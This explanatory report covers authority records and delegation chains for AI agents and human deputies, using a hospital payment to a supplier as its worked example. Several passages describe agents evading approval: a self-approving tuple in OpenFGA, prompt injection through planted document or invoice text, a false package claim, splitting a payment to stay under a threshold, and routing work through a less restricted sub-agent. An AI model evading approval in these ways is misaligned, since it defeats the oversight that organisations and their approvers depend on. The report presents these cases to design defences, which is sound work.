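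OpenFGA's *Setup Access Control* describes separate roles for programs that may write tuples and programs that may change the schema. OpenFGA keeps these roles as tuples in a separate store. The feature is experimental, and OpenFGA advises against using it in production, so a hospital would need other controls around the service. The hospital would also need to monitor what callers send, because OpenFGA lets a caller add tuples that exist only for one check. An agent with that option could add a tuple that causes its own request to be approved.

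Lee and Lee propose a general principle: an agent should be subject to the rules but never their author. By "author" they mean whoever makes a rule binding, so an agent may still draft one. They studied dataspaces, in which companies share data under agreements that software enforces, and set out four conditions:

1. Publishing a rule is not among the actions available to the agent.
2. The publishing system requires an approval issued by a separate approval service.
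3. No sequence of the agent's actions can produce such an approval.
4. Every agreement uses the terms that the data's owner has stored at that moment.

If these hold, nothing the agent does can by itself change the published rules, and every right it holds was in those rules when the agent received it. The proof is short, and Lee and Lee call the result "shallow by design". They also tested whether a party could negotiate wider rights. In four attempts, the provider's software accepted the request but sent back an agreement containing only the published terms.

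At the hospital, the purchasing agent would have no tool for adding deputies. The record would accept a new deputy only if Priya confirmed the change through a service the agent could not reach. The payment gateway would use the stored limit, whatever figure the agent quoted.

An agent can still influence what a person signs. Lee and Lee acknowledge this, and write that treating their result as a security guarantee mistakes it for "the system's smaller half". For example, a drafting agent may read a document that contains planted instructions and produce a harmful rule. If a busy approver signs the draft, the rule takes effect even though every condition has been met.

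To see how much such drafts could change, they made 90 separate edits to one agreement and compared the outcomes of 344,512 possible requests before and after each edit. If published without review, 75 of the edits would have changed what the system allowed or weakened a duty. Six of those changed only a label, for instance by reclassifying a shipment's recipient from an identity to a public trade fact. All six allowed requests that the system had previously refused, but a filter that compared only the policy text missed them because that text had not changed.

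The hospital could have the same problem if its rules exempted "routine suppliers" from approval. While tidying the supplier list, an agent might draft a change that labels Northway as routine, and the £48,000 payment would no longer need approval. Lee and Lee propose sending every change of label to two reviewers. They would also show reviewers exactly what changed, cap the number of flagged drafts per reviewer, and tie each approval to one exact draft.

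These measures take staff time. In simulations, a central team needed one approver for every 20 to 138 participating companies, depending on how many drafts arrived. The edits were chosen to test the filter, so the results show that such changes are possible but don't measure how common they are. Flagged edits were counted as sent for review, but the tests didn't cover whether a reviewer would notice the problem.

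### Who is entitled to state a fact

Facts also reach a verifier as claims in emails and documents. Louck and colleagues studied a similar problem in software agents that choose between code packages. In their example, the publisher of the package poolwarden writes in its description that a competitor, connreef, is no longer under development. The claim is false, but the agent believes it and installs poolwarden.

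Their remedy is to check standing, which means whether a speaker is entitled to make a claim about its subject. The rule takes a speaker s, a subject u, a predicate p (the kind of thing claimed) and a value v:

ADMISSIBLE(s, u, p, v) is true if s = u or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p), and false otherwise

AUTHORITY(p) is the set of parties entitled to make that kind of claim about anyone. Poolwarden's publisher may describe its own package but is not entitled to announce that connreef is out of development, so the rule rejects the claim. The rule does not use the value v, so it needs no evidence about whether the claim is true.

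When Louck and colleagues told the agent which publisher each package description came from, it still chose the attacker's package in all 72 test cases. A gate based on standing removed the offending sentence and had the agent decide again. This stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded without the gate and changed none of 348 honest choices.

The rule is a simple lookup, but a language model must first extract the claims from the text, and it makes mistakes. In 600 pairs of ordinary product descriptions, at least one of two models flagged eight pairs, but both flagged only two.

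The rule would reject "Tom has approved, go ahead" in the Northway email unless it came from Tom or from someone entitled to report approvals, such as the operator of the finance system. But a hospital could not adopt the rule unchanged, because it lets speakers make any claim about themselves. Tom could write "I am Priya's deputy" and the claim would be admissible.

In `budget:supplies#deputy@user:tom`, the object is the budget, so the hospital can treat the tuple as a claim about the budget and let only Priya make it. That would stop Tom from appointing himself. The rule would still accept a limit for Tom that Priya mistyped as £500,000, because she is entitled to set it.

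## Delegation chains

A delegation chain is the sequence of grants that links whoever acts or approves to the original holder of the authority. The Northway payment depends on two chains, which both start with the hospital:

- The chain of acting runs from the hospital to the purchasing agent to the payment sub-agent.
- The chain of approving runs from the hospital to Priya to Tom.

The first explains why the sub-agent may submit payments at all. The second explains why Tom's "yes" can count as the hospital's approval.

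Suppose the payment gateway records only the chain of acting, and the sub-agent submits version 2 of the invoice on 4 June. The gateway confirms that the hospital assigned the purchasing agent to settle supplier invoices, that the purchasing agent passed this invoice to the sub-agent, and that both agents' credentials are genuine and in date. It therefore releases £48,000 to the new bank account. But Lena does not approve version 2 until 5 June, and Tom approved only version 1, so nobody has approved this payment.

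If the gateway checked only the approval, any program that attached Lena's approval of the invoice could trigger the payment, including one that the hospital never asked to pay anybody. The gateway has to check both chains for the same payment.

Most work on delegation to AI agents concerns the chain of acting. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) define authenticated delegation as letting an outside party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions it needs. The payment sub-agent could pass all three checks on 4 June.

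### How authority narrows along a chain

Attenuation is the rule that each grant may keep or narrow authority but never widen it. Take a chain of n grants with scopes S₁ to Sₙ and limits L₁ to Lₙ. The person or agent at the end has this authority:

S = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

L = min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

The effective scope contains only what every grant in the chain allows, and the effective limit is the smallest one. For Tom, this gives:

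| Grant | Scope | Limit | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital to Priya | Invoices on the supplies budget | £60,000 | While Priya holds the post |
| Priya to Tom | Invoices on the supplies budget | £50,000 | 1 to 14 June |
| Tom's effective authority | Invoices on the supplies budget | £50,000 | 1 to 14 June, while Priya holds the post |

Attenuation also limits the damage if Priya mistypes Tom's limit as £500,000, because she cannot give him more than her own £60,000.

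Systems handle such an entry differently. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes the smaller figure when one agent calls another. Under this rule, Tom could approve up to £60,000, £10,000 more than Priya intended, and the typing error could go unnoticed. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) proposes that a verifier compare each grant with the one before it and reject the whole chain if any grant is wider. Tom could then approve nothing until Priya corrected the entry. For large payments, rejection seems better, because a day's delay usually costs less than a hidden error.

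Madhira's comparison works differently for each type of condition. A deputy's spending ceiling must be no higher than the original, and the dates must fall within the original dates. A list of allowed suppliers may only shrink, while a list of banned suppliers may grow. A pattern such as "any file under claims/" may be narrowed to match fewer files but not widened to match others. Leaving out a condition counts as widening the grant. If Priya could approve invoices only from listed suppliers and Tom's grant did not mention suppliers, the verifier would reject Tom's grant.

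The simple Northway schema in the previous section does not enforce attenuation. It attaches Tom's deputyship directly to the budget, so a check on Tom never looks at Priya's limit. A small change fixes this:

```
type user
  relations
    define deputy: [user with limit_and_dates]
type budget
  relations
    define holder: [user with limit]
    define power_to_approve: holder or deputy from holder
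```

The record now names Tom as Priya's deputy, and a check can reach his entry only through hers. An invoice has to meet the conditions on both entries, so the lower of the two limits always applies.

A limit on each payment does not control the total. Suppose the purchasing agent has £100,000 left to spend and starts three payment sub-agents at once. If each link took the smaller of two figures, each sub-agent could receive a budget of £100,000. Tripathi and colleagues therefore add a second rule that what the parent keeps plus what it sets aside for all its sub-agents must not exceed what it had left. The software must reserve each share in a single step, or two sub-agents could claim the same money.

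### Speaking for someone

The classic formal account of delegation is *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993) by Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows, Butler Lampson and Gordon Plotkin. In their logic, a person, machine or cryptographic key "says" a statement when it issues that statement. The relation "speaks for" then has a simple meaning:

If A speaks for B, and A says s, then B says s.

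The "speaks for" relation forms chains. If a key speaks for the payment sub-agent, and the sub-agent speaks for the purchasing agent, then a message signed with the key counts as coming from the purchasing agent. A verifier can trace a signed request back to its origin one link at a time.

The relation is too strong for Tom, however. If he speaks for Priya without restriction, every statement he makes counts as hers, including an approval for £55,000. He can also appoint a deputy of his own. Systems based on this logic usually have a hand-off rule, under which Priya can make someone speak for her by saying so. Suppose Tom tries to pass his role to a colleague, Sam:

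1. Tom speaks for Priya.
2. Tom says, "Sam speaks for Priya."
3. From steps 1 and 2, Priya says, "Sam speaks for Priya."
4. By the hand-off rule, Sam speaks for Priya.

But Priya's grant does not allow Tom to pass on the role. The 1993 calculus includes a more cautious form, "Tom for Priya", in which a request includes both names. An access list can then give Tom fewer permissions when he acts for Priya than it gives Priya.

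### The ban on sub-delegation

The law has long restricted the step that Tom took with Sam. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that a representative at common law may not delegate their authority unless the principal has expressly or impliedly agreed. This rule, known by the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate may not delegate"), protects the principal's choice of whose judgment to rely on. Purely ministerial acts, which need no judgment, are an exception, so Tom could ask a clerk to file the paperwork for his decision but not to make the decision.

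The paper argues that the rule does not govern an AI agent that creates another, because an AI agent is not an agent in law. But the reason for the rule may apply even more strongly, since software can create sub-agents faster than any principal could review them. In the paper's proposed system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), the principal gives or withholds consent in advance through a legal instrument that software can read. The instrument specifies whether an agent may create others, for what purpose, how many and to what depth. Each sub-agent gets a credential, derived from its creator's, that caps its permissions.

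AULA also bars an agent from approving a request that its own sub-agent has escalated. Otherwise the purchasing agent could create a sub-agent and approve that sub-agent's requests itself. AULA is still a design, and its safeguards have yet to be tested in simulations.

Other systems express the ban as a number, K, the number of further steps along the chain that a recipient's authority may be passed. Tom has K = 0. If the purchasing agent has K = 1, it may create the payment sub-agent, but the sub-agent may not create another. The revised schema builds in Tom's limit because "deputy from holder" follows only one step, so an entry naming Sam as Tom's deputy would have no effect on the budget.

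A depth limit does not restrict the number of sub-agents an agent may create. An agent with K = 1 could still create a thousand, so AULA also limits that number.

### Tracing an agent's authority to a person

Ibrahim and Li, whose relation-based design for agents appeared in the previous section, distinguish six types of delegation. Several of them can apply to one grant:

| Type | What the delegate may do | Northway example |
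|---|---|---|
| Full | Anything the delegator may do | Tom stands in for Priya in everything |
| Scoped | Only certain actions or resources | Tom approves invoices on the supplies budget |
| Conditional | Act only when stated conditions hold | Tom approves only from the hospital's network |
| Depth-bounded | Pass authority on a fixed number of times | Tom may not name another deputy |
| Temporal | Act only within a period | Tom is deputy from 1 to 14 June |
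| Group | Act only if several people authorise it | Two directors must agree to a deputy |

Ibrahim and Li equate full delegation with unconditional "speaks for". Their published schema handles dates and other conditions directly. Limiting the depth of a delegation chain requires one additional relation for each permitted step, and group delegation requires the separate approval-counting program mentioned earlier.

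Their rule that an agent needs both an active session and a chain back to a permitted person amounts to membership of two sets. Set A contains the agents with an active session in the part of the organisation that a folder belongs to, or in a larger part that contains it. Set B contains the agents that a chain of delegations connects to a person who may view the folder. In the example of Bob and his agent, the record holds five facts:

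1. Bob has delegated to agent1 for one hour.
2. Session s1 belongs to agent1.
3. The engineering department's scope holds session s1.
4. The folder belongs to the engineering department's scope.
5. Bob may view the folder.

Facts 2, 3 and 4 put agent1 in set A, and facts 1 and 5 put it in set B. Access here requires all five facts, so if Bob loses his right to view the folder, agent1 loses access too, without anyone having to edit the agent's entry.

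Ibrahim and Li prove two main results about adding these rules to an organisation's existing ones. First, the addition does not change what any existing user may do. Second, a check grants an agent a permission only if there is a person who has that permission, an unbroken chain of valid delegations from that person to the agent, and an active session in a suitable scope. An agent therefore loses the permission if removing a grant leaves no such combination. The proofs assume, among other things, that only people can start a chain and that the agents are new to the system.

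The second result prevents an agent from having a permission that no person behind it has. It does not ensure that a sub-agent stays within the narrower task its parent set, because Ibrahim and Li leave the general ordering of scopes to whoever writes the policy. In their example of a coding assistant, a developer delegates to a planning agent, which lets one sub-agent read documents and another change code. One document contains a planted instruction to publish the code. The reading agent cannot obey it if the policy separates reading from writing. But if the reading agent's summary leads the planning agent to order the change, the coding agent can make it under a valid chain.

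The hospital could face the same attack through text planted in an invoice. The purchasing agent might treat the text as genuine and instruct the payment sub-agent. The sub-agent's chain of acting would be valid, so the chain of approving would be the remaining safeguard.

Another gap in the published schema is that a session entry names the agent but not the user whose delegation it runs under. Suppose agent1 works for both Bob, who may view the folder, and Carol, who may not. If agent1 opens an engineering session for Carol's task while Bob's delegation is still valid, agent1 is in both sets and could read the folder on Carol's behalf. A hospital using this design should record which user's task each session serves and check that the delegation comes from that user.

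The hospital would also have to choose which permissions agents can inherit. It could let them inherit permission to submit payments. If it also let them inherit permission to approve payments, an assistant agent with a delegation from Lena could approve the Northway invoice, and both chains would end with a software agent.

To measure how long these checks take, Ibrahim and Li built synthetic records modelled on Google Drive and on Slack. They ran 1,000 operations on each record with and without the agent rules. In the largest Drive case, which had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 tuples, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds with the agent rules and 5.3 without them. Across all 13 cases, the agent rules increased the median time by at most 32 per cent.

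The mean rose more, to as much as 2.2 times the original, because a few checks in the larger records were slow. The tests with agents also included one change to the record for every four checks, whereas the baseline included none, so the changes may account for some of the increase. The chains were short, with at most two steps after the first agent.

### Delegation chains in tokens

A token can carry a delegation chain from one system to another. The main published standard is IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), also known as RFC 8693, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It defines a field called "act", for actor. One actor entry can sit inside another, so a token for the Northway payment could contain:

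```
{
  "sub": "purchasing-clerk",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" identifies the person for whom the agents act. The outer "act" entry identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies an earlier actor.

For access decisions, the standard says a recipient must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor; earlier actors are "informational only". If the hospital had suspended the purchasing agent an hour ago, a gateway following the standard could log that agent's place in the chain but could not refuse the payment on that basis. An expiry date inside an "act" entry has no meaning. The token service therefore has to apply any narrowing of authority when it issues the new token, and the gateway has to rely on the service having done so.

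Another field, "may_act", names a party that is allowed to become the actor. It could name the payment sub-agent in advance. Neither field records that Tom or Lena approved anything.

Two proposals to the IETF would make the history more useful. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in the existing standard, which has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain across successive exchanges. It defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether the chain is only declared or also verified. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors, including each actor's entity type, across several kinds of token.

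South and colleagues propose extending OAuth and the identity standard OpenID Connect with a signed delegation credential. It identifies the agent and the user and lists the agent's permissions, with restrictions on when they apply. It can also describe what the agent cannot do. In their example, a doctor's text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it a video assessment that it cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks a standard warning about missing information. A credential stating the agent's limits could have led the portal to request a human review.

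The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published an analysis called *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in 2025. Ibrahim and Li draw on it to require that agents have their own identities instead of impersonating users, and that authority narrow along a delegation chain.

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), one of two proposals named AAuth, gives each agent its own cryptographic key and relies on a "person server" to manage what a user has consented to. An agent may have sub-agents, but they may not have any of their own. A sub-agent must request access from the person server through its parent, which can refuse or narrow the request. The person server records which agent is the parent, but the token that reaches the resource does not include that information. A hospital gateway would therefore depend on the person server to have checked the chain.

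Hardt also rejects a strict subset rule, under which a service called by another service may do no more than its caller. In the draft's example, a flight-booking service calls a payment processor to charge a card. The rule would block this ordinary booking because neither the user nor the user's agent could ever charge the card directly. The person server instead evaluates each step against the user's intent and the agent's stated mission.

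The objection is sound, but it is not a reason to reject attenuation. Madhira distinguishes delegation, in which authority passes down a chain, from calling a service that acts under its own authority. The hospital's bank can move money between accounts in ways that nobody at the hospital can, and it uses its own authority to do so rather than authority delegated by Priya. Attenuation should apply to the authority that the hospital passes on. Madhira recommends that organisations generally deal with each other through service calls, because a delegation chain that crosses organisations makes it harder to establish whose rules applied and who was responsible.

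| Design | What the recipient learns about the chain | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IETF token exchange | Current actor, with earlier actors for information only | Published standard |
| South and colleagues | The agent, its user and its permissions | Research proposal |
| Prasad and colleagues | All or part of the chain, depending on the profile | Draft of June 2026, expiring on 17 December |
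| McGuinness | Actors in a consistent format | First draft expired on 1 November |
| Hardt | Nothing about a sub-agent's parent | Individual draft, version 11, expiring in March 2027 |

An Internet-Draft expires within six months unless its writers renew it, and the IETF does not endorse an individual's draft by hosting it. A hospital buying a payment system now can therefore count on only the 2020 standard to be stable.

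### Approval requirements along a chain

A purchasing agent that needs approval for large payments might avoid the requirement by giving the job to a less restricted sub-agent. Tripathi and colleagues block this route. Write H(a) = 1 if an agent's rules require human approval for action a, and H(a) = 0 if they do not. When agent i calls agent j, the requirement becomes:

Hᵢ→ⱼ(a) = Hᵢ(a) ∨ Hⱼ(a)

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the call needs approval if either agent's rules require it. Suppose the purchasing agent needs approval for payments above £25,000, while the payment sub-agent, which the hospital first set up to refund small sums, has no such rule. For the Northway payment, the result is 1 ∨ 0 = 1, so the payment still needs approval.

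The same calculation applies to the whole path. Tripathi and colleagues prove that if any agent on the path requires approval for an action, their procedure will not release the action without evidence of approval. The proof is that combining values with "or" always gives 1 if any of them is 1.

The lemma preserves the requirement for an approval but does not determine who can give it. In the algebra, "approved" is a yes-or-no fact. If the hospital's software set it to "yes" after reading "Tom has approved, go ahead", the procedure would release the payment. The hospital has to define "approved" using the other chain, so that the value is "yes" only if someone whose power to approve traces back to the hospital has approved this payment.

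The lemma also applies only to a single action. An agent could avoid the need for approval by splitting the £48,000 invoice into two payments of £24,000, each below the £25,000 threshold. The hospital can prevent this by applying the threshold to the invoice total.

Tripathi and colleagues report that, in tests, their system intervened in 94.8 per cent of events that broke the policy and completed 86.9 per cent of tasks. They distinguish between having the wrong facts about an action and making the wrong decision from correct facts, and their proofs address only wrong decisions. If the software misread £48,000 as £4,800, no approval requirement would arise anywhere on the path.

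### If Priya leaves her post

Suppose Priya resigns while on leave and her post ends on 8 June, but Tom was due to remain her deputy until 14 June. Under a cascading rule, ending Priya's authority also ends every grant that depends on it, so Tom can approve nothing from 8 June. Under a non-cascading rule, he remains deputy until 14 June unless someone removes him.

Deleting Priya's entry has different effects in the two versions of the Northway schema. In the original, Tom keeps his power because his entry belongs to the budget. In the revised version, he loses it because a check reaches him only through Priya. Whoever designed the schema might have made this choice without noticing.

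Madhira requires cascading revocation for agent credentials, which fits strict attenuation. If Priya's authority ended on 8 June, any authority derived from it must end by then too. The case for cascading revocation is strongest when the original authority is suspect. If the hospital discovered that an intruder had been using Priya's account, it would want to immediately stop every deputy appointed through that account. The same applies to a faulty purchasing agent, whose sub-agents could otherwise continue making payments. According to AULA, a single revocation will reach every sub-agent.

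An early database authorisation model by Patricia Griffiths and Bradford Wade (1976) allowed only cascading revocation. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (1997), by Elisa Bertino, Pierangela Samarati and Sushil Jajodia, added a non-cascading form. This form is most clearly useful when someone changes jobs, because their past grants may have been proper and deleting them would interrupt colleagues' work until somebody issued them again. In the hospital, cascading would remove the deputy just when the budget had no holder. If the rules treat Priya's nomination as an act of the budget holder's office, Tom's role can reasonably continue after she leaves that office.

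Cascading revocation does not necessarily remove every grant below the one revoked. In the Griffiths and Wade model, a grant survives if it has another valid source. The same is true in Ibrahim and Li's design. If Priya and Lena have each delegated to an agent and Priya's delegation is revoked, the agent keeps whatever Lena's chain supports. An administrator who wants to stop an agent completely therefore has to find every chain that leads to it.

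Revocation can also take time to cascade. Under Hardt's draft, cancelling a parent agent's grant makes its sub-agents' next requests for access fail, but access tokens they already have can work for up to an hour. The draft provides for revocation messages to the resources that accept these tokens, but a resource that receives no message keeps accepting a token until it expires. The draft recommends shorter-lived tokens for anyone who needs access to end immediately.

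For AI agents, cascading revocation is the sensible default, because restarting a sub-agent is a small inconvenience compared with the risk of letting one run after its authority has ended. For human deputies, the reason for the revocation should matter. If Priya simply resigned, the hospital could let Tom continue until 14 June or until a new budget holder decides otherwise, but if it suspected fraud, it could suspend him immediately. To apply that rule, the authority record would need to store who appointed Tom, whether Priya acted personally or as budget holder, and why her authority ended. The ten tuples in the original Northway record don't include any of this information.

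## Designated approvers

A delegation chain shows how Tom came to have Priya's authority, but not why Priya had it. She had it because she was the budget holder, and under a hospital rule, payments above £25,000 need the budget holder's approval. A rule that names the office entitled to make a certain kind of decision is a designation, and whoever holds that office is the designated approver. Delegation then passes on some or all of the office-holder's authority.

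If Priya resigns, her delegation to Tom may lapse, but the rule still designates the budget holder as approver. Her successor can approve invoices from the first day without any grant from her. A payment system that lists Priya by name as the approver for supplies doesn't record that her authority comes from her post, so somebody has to find and edit the entry whenever a new person takes over.

US federal purchasing grants authority through both job titles and personal appointments. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 1.6* (2026), only contracting officers may sign contracts for the government. In some agencies, a few senior officials are contracting officers solely because of their positions. Officers at lower levels need a written certificate of appointment, often called a warrant, which states any special limits on their authority. A verifier could therefore rely on the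 job title of one of those senior officials but would need to see anyone else's certificate. The exception is very small purchases, which agencies can authorise staff to make through a different written appointment, so someone without a certificate may still have some authority.

### Recording an office and its holder

A schema can separate an office from its holder by treating the office as an object:

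```
type office
  relations
    define holder: [user with dates]
    define acting: [user with dates]
    define occupant: holder or acting
type budget
  relations
    define approving_office: [office with limit]
    define power_to_approve: occupant from approving_office
```

Priya's authority then rests on two facts:

| Tuple | Condition |
|---|---|
| `budget:supplies#approving_office@office:supplies-holder` | Up to £60,000 |
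| `office:supplies-holder#holder@user:priya` | From the date of her appointment |

The upper entry is the designation, which changes only when the hospital amends its rules. The lower entry is Priya's appointment, which changes when staff move. The hospital can let the finance committee write designations and the personnel department write appointments. A mistake by the personnel department could then appoint the wrong person to the office, but it could not raise the office's limit.

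Limits can also belong to a person. US officials who appoint contracting officers must weigh the complexity and value of the purchases against the candidate's experience, training and judgment, so two people with the same title may have different limits. If both the office and the person have a limit, a payment of amount a must satisfy:

a ≤ min(L_office, L_person)

A new budget holder with a personal limit of £20,000 could not approve the Northway invoice, even though the office's limit is £60,000.

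The rules must also define the amount that counts towards a threshold. The Department of Energy's *Part 1* (2025), which sets out interim wording for the federal regulation, includes the value of all options in that amount. A one-year contract for $20,000 with options for two more years at the same price counts as $60,000. A verifier that used only the first year's price could send the contract to an officer whose limit was too low.

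### Acting appointments and quorums

A deputy and an acting office-holder may do the same work, but their authority comes from different sources. As Priya's deputy, Tom has only the authority she gave him. If the hospital appointed him acting budget holder, he would hold the office. His limit would rise to £60,000 unless the appointment set a lower one, and he could name his own deputy if the rules let budget holders do so.

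The schema above treats a holder and an acting holder alike, so Priya could still approve invoices while on leave. That may be convenient, but if one approver refuses a supplier, the supplier could try the other. If a hospital wants only one approver at a time, the acting appointment has to suspend Priya's power and record when the suspension ends.

Some decisions need a quorum, which is a minimum number of approvers. Let E be the set of people entitled to approve, A the set of people who have approved, and k the number required. The quorum is met when:

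|A ∩ E| ≥ k

The formula counts each person once, however many offices they hold or times they click. Suppose a purchase needs approval from two directors, and Lena is both finance director and acting estates director. Software that counted offices would accept two approvals from Lena, so the purchase could go ahead without a second person's opinion.

When a quorum is expressed as a proportion, the rules have to specify whether empty posts count. A majority of six director posts is four, but if two posts are empty, a majority of the remaining directors is three. A verifier cannot work out from the word "majority" which number applies.

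### Empty posts, rival holders and senior staff

When an office is vacant, a check on it returns "no" for everybody. This is safe, but payments stop. The four set operations described earlier cannot solve the problem, because none of them tests whether a set is empty. A trusted program or a person has to notice the vacancy and add an acting appointment. The hospital could instead make authority pass automatically to another office, but then anyone able to delete Priya's entry could change who approves her invoices. Requiring a named official to make the acting appointment is slower but harder to abuse.

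Two people can also appear to hold one office. Suppose Priya's post ends on 8 June and Amir succeeds her that day, but the finance system keeps her entry until 30 June. A relation can contain any number of people, so the check returns "yes" for both. To prevent this, the hospital can treat one register as authoritative for each office and have it reject a second holder with overlapping dates. If two entries still conflict, the verifier should trace each appointment to the official who made it and hold the payment until someone with the authority to resolve the conflict does so. If the payment is urgent, the hospital could ask both Priya and Amir to approve it, which is sufficient as long as one of them actually holds the office.

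The federal rules require appointing officials to keep copies of every appointment still in force, and they bar retroactive terminations. Under the same principle, an invoice that Priya approved on 7 June would stay approved after her appointment ended.

Rank causes a different mistake. Lena is senior to Priya and has a higher limit, so it is tempting to assume that she can approve anything Priya can. Suppose the hospital designates the budget holder for payments up to £60,000 and the finance director for payments up to £100,000. If the finance director's lower bound is l and her upper bound is u, the rule has two possible readings:

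- Exclusive bands: she may approve if l < a ≤ u.
- Cumulative bands: she may approve if a ≤ u.

With l = £60,000 and u = £100,000, the £48,000 invoice fails under exclusive bands and passes under cumulative ones. A hospital can have good reason to choose either, because exclusive bands keep decisions with the person who knows the budget, while cumulative bands let someone else approve payments when that person is away. The Northway facts include Lena's ceiling but not which type of band applies, so the hospital has to record the type, and a verifier should not infer it from her title.

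Under the federal rules, seniority is no substitute for contracting authority. The US health department's supplement, *Subpart 301.6—Career Development, Contracting Authority, and Responsibilities*, warns that contractors take a risk if they follow directions from any federal official other than the contracting officer. Even a contracting officer's representative, who monitors the technical work and may deal with the supplier every day, has no authority to change the price, quantity or delivery terms. The representative's written designation must state the extent, limits and period of the authority, and that the representative cannot pass it on. An authority record would need much the same fields.

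### Who bears the risk of a mistake

Contracting officers can bind the government only to the extent of the authority delegated to them. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp v. Merrill* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a limit of this kind strictly. In March 1945, wheat growers in Idaho applied for insurance from a corporation wholly owned by the federal government. They told its local agent, a county committee, that 400 of their 460 acres were spring wheat reseeded on land already sown with winter wheat. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable, and the corporation accepted their application, which did not mention the reseeding.

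Drought destroyed most of the crop in July. The corporation then refused to pay for the reseeded land, because regulations it had published in February excluded such wheat. A jury awarded the growers their whole loss, and Idaho's supreme court upheld the award, reasoning that a private insurer would have been bound by what its agent knew.

The US Supreme Court reversed that decision. It accepted that the growers had reasonably believed the committee, and assumed that they could have recovered from a private insurer, against whom apparent authority would normally help. But it held that anyone dealing with the government bears the risk that an official has exceeded his authority, even if the official does not know the limit. Publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, gave the growers legal notice of the regulations whether or not they had read them.

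Four justices dissented. Justice Jackson thought it absurd to expect every farmer to know what the Federal Register contained, and argued that a grower who tried to read it all would never have time to plant. The majority had quoted an older maxim that people "must turn square corners when they deal with the Government". Jackson replied that this duty should not be "a one-way street".

Jackson's objection is weaker if the government makes officials' limits available, because a supplier's software can then look up a limit in a second. The codified federal regulation requires information about contracting officers' limits to be readily available to the public. The corresponding section of the Department of Energy's interim text omits this requirement. It requires the appointing authority to give the officer clear written instructions, but these do not help a supplier who cannot see them.

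The codified and interim texts are both in use. The Department of Homeland Security has instructed its contracting officers to follow the interim text instead of the codified one. In June 2026, the council responsible for the regulation proposed permanent replacements for 20 parts, as the law firm Pillsbury reports in *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). The rule on contracting officers' authority has moved from section 1.602-1 to 1.402-1. A verifier that cites a rule by number therefore needs to record which version the agency was using at the time.

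The codified Federal Acquisition Regulation lets the head of a contracting activity ratify an unauthorised commitment if, among other conditions, the government benefits from it, the price is fair, and funds are available and were available when the commitment was made. The head may delegate this power, but not below the chief of the contracting office. The authority record therefore also needs to show which offices rank above which, because a limit on the number of steps in a delegation chain cannot express that restriction.

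### Proving an office to an outsider

Northway cannot inspect the hospital's personnel files to check whether Lena is the finance director. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for organisations, has designed credentials for this purpose, called verifiable legal entity identifiers (vLEIs). GLEIF qualifies an issuer, the issuer gives the hospital a credential, and the hospital authorises a further credential for a person in an official role. This creates a chain of signatures that Northway's software can follow from Lena's credential back to GLEIF.

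The official role credential identifies the organisation, the person and the role. Another type of credential covers roles that arise in a particular business relationship, such as an authorised buyer. Northway cannot tell from either credential alone that a finance director may approve £48,000 from the supplies budget. That information has to come from the hospital's own rules.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

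Some laws require an approver to have more than the right title. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An authority record can hold a grant of authority and the date of a training course. Competence is harder to record, because someone can pass a course and still be unable to recognise a bad output.

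Article 14(5) adds a quorum for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Software can check that two different people confirmed the match, but it is less able to establish that they did so separately, because the second person may have copied the first.

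Neither article applied on 5 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, shortly before most of the Act's rules took effect. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments delay the first three sections of Chapter III, which include both articles. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which lists EU product safety laws. Paying supplier invoices is not an Annex III use, so the hospital's rules are modelled on the Act but not required by it.

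### A company's design for an authority record

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that brings offices, limits and quorums into one record. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, which makes the system. The paper contains no test results.

The central record specifies who may act, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and for how long. It also sets out any quorum or separation-of-duties requirements and the terms for amending or withdrawing the authority. ChainIT keeps successive versions, so an auditor can see which rules applied to an old payment. A person can carry a smaller credential that refers to the record, but the credential's validity depends on the record's current state.

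In the paper's example, a company called Acme lets Jane, its finance director, approve vendor payments up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 also need a second approver. Jane has authorised a purchasing agent to pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent pays a $3,800 invoice from one of them without any human action. When it proposes to pay $50,000 to a new vendor, Jane and the second approver must both approve that exact payment. Their approval does not raise the agent's limit, so its next $50,000 proposal needs approval too.

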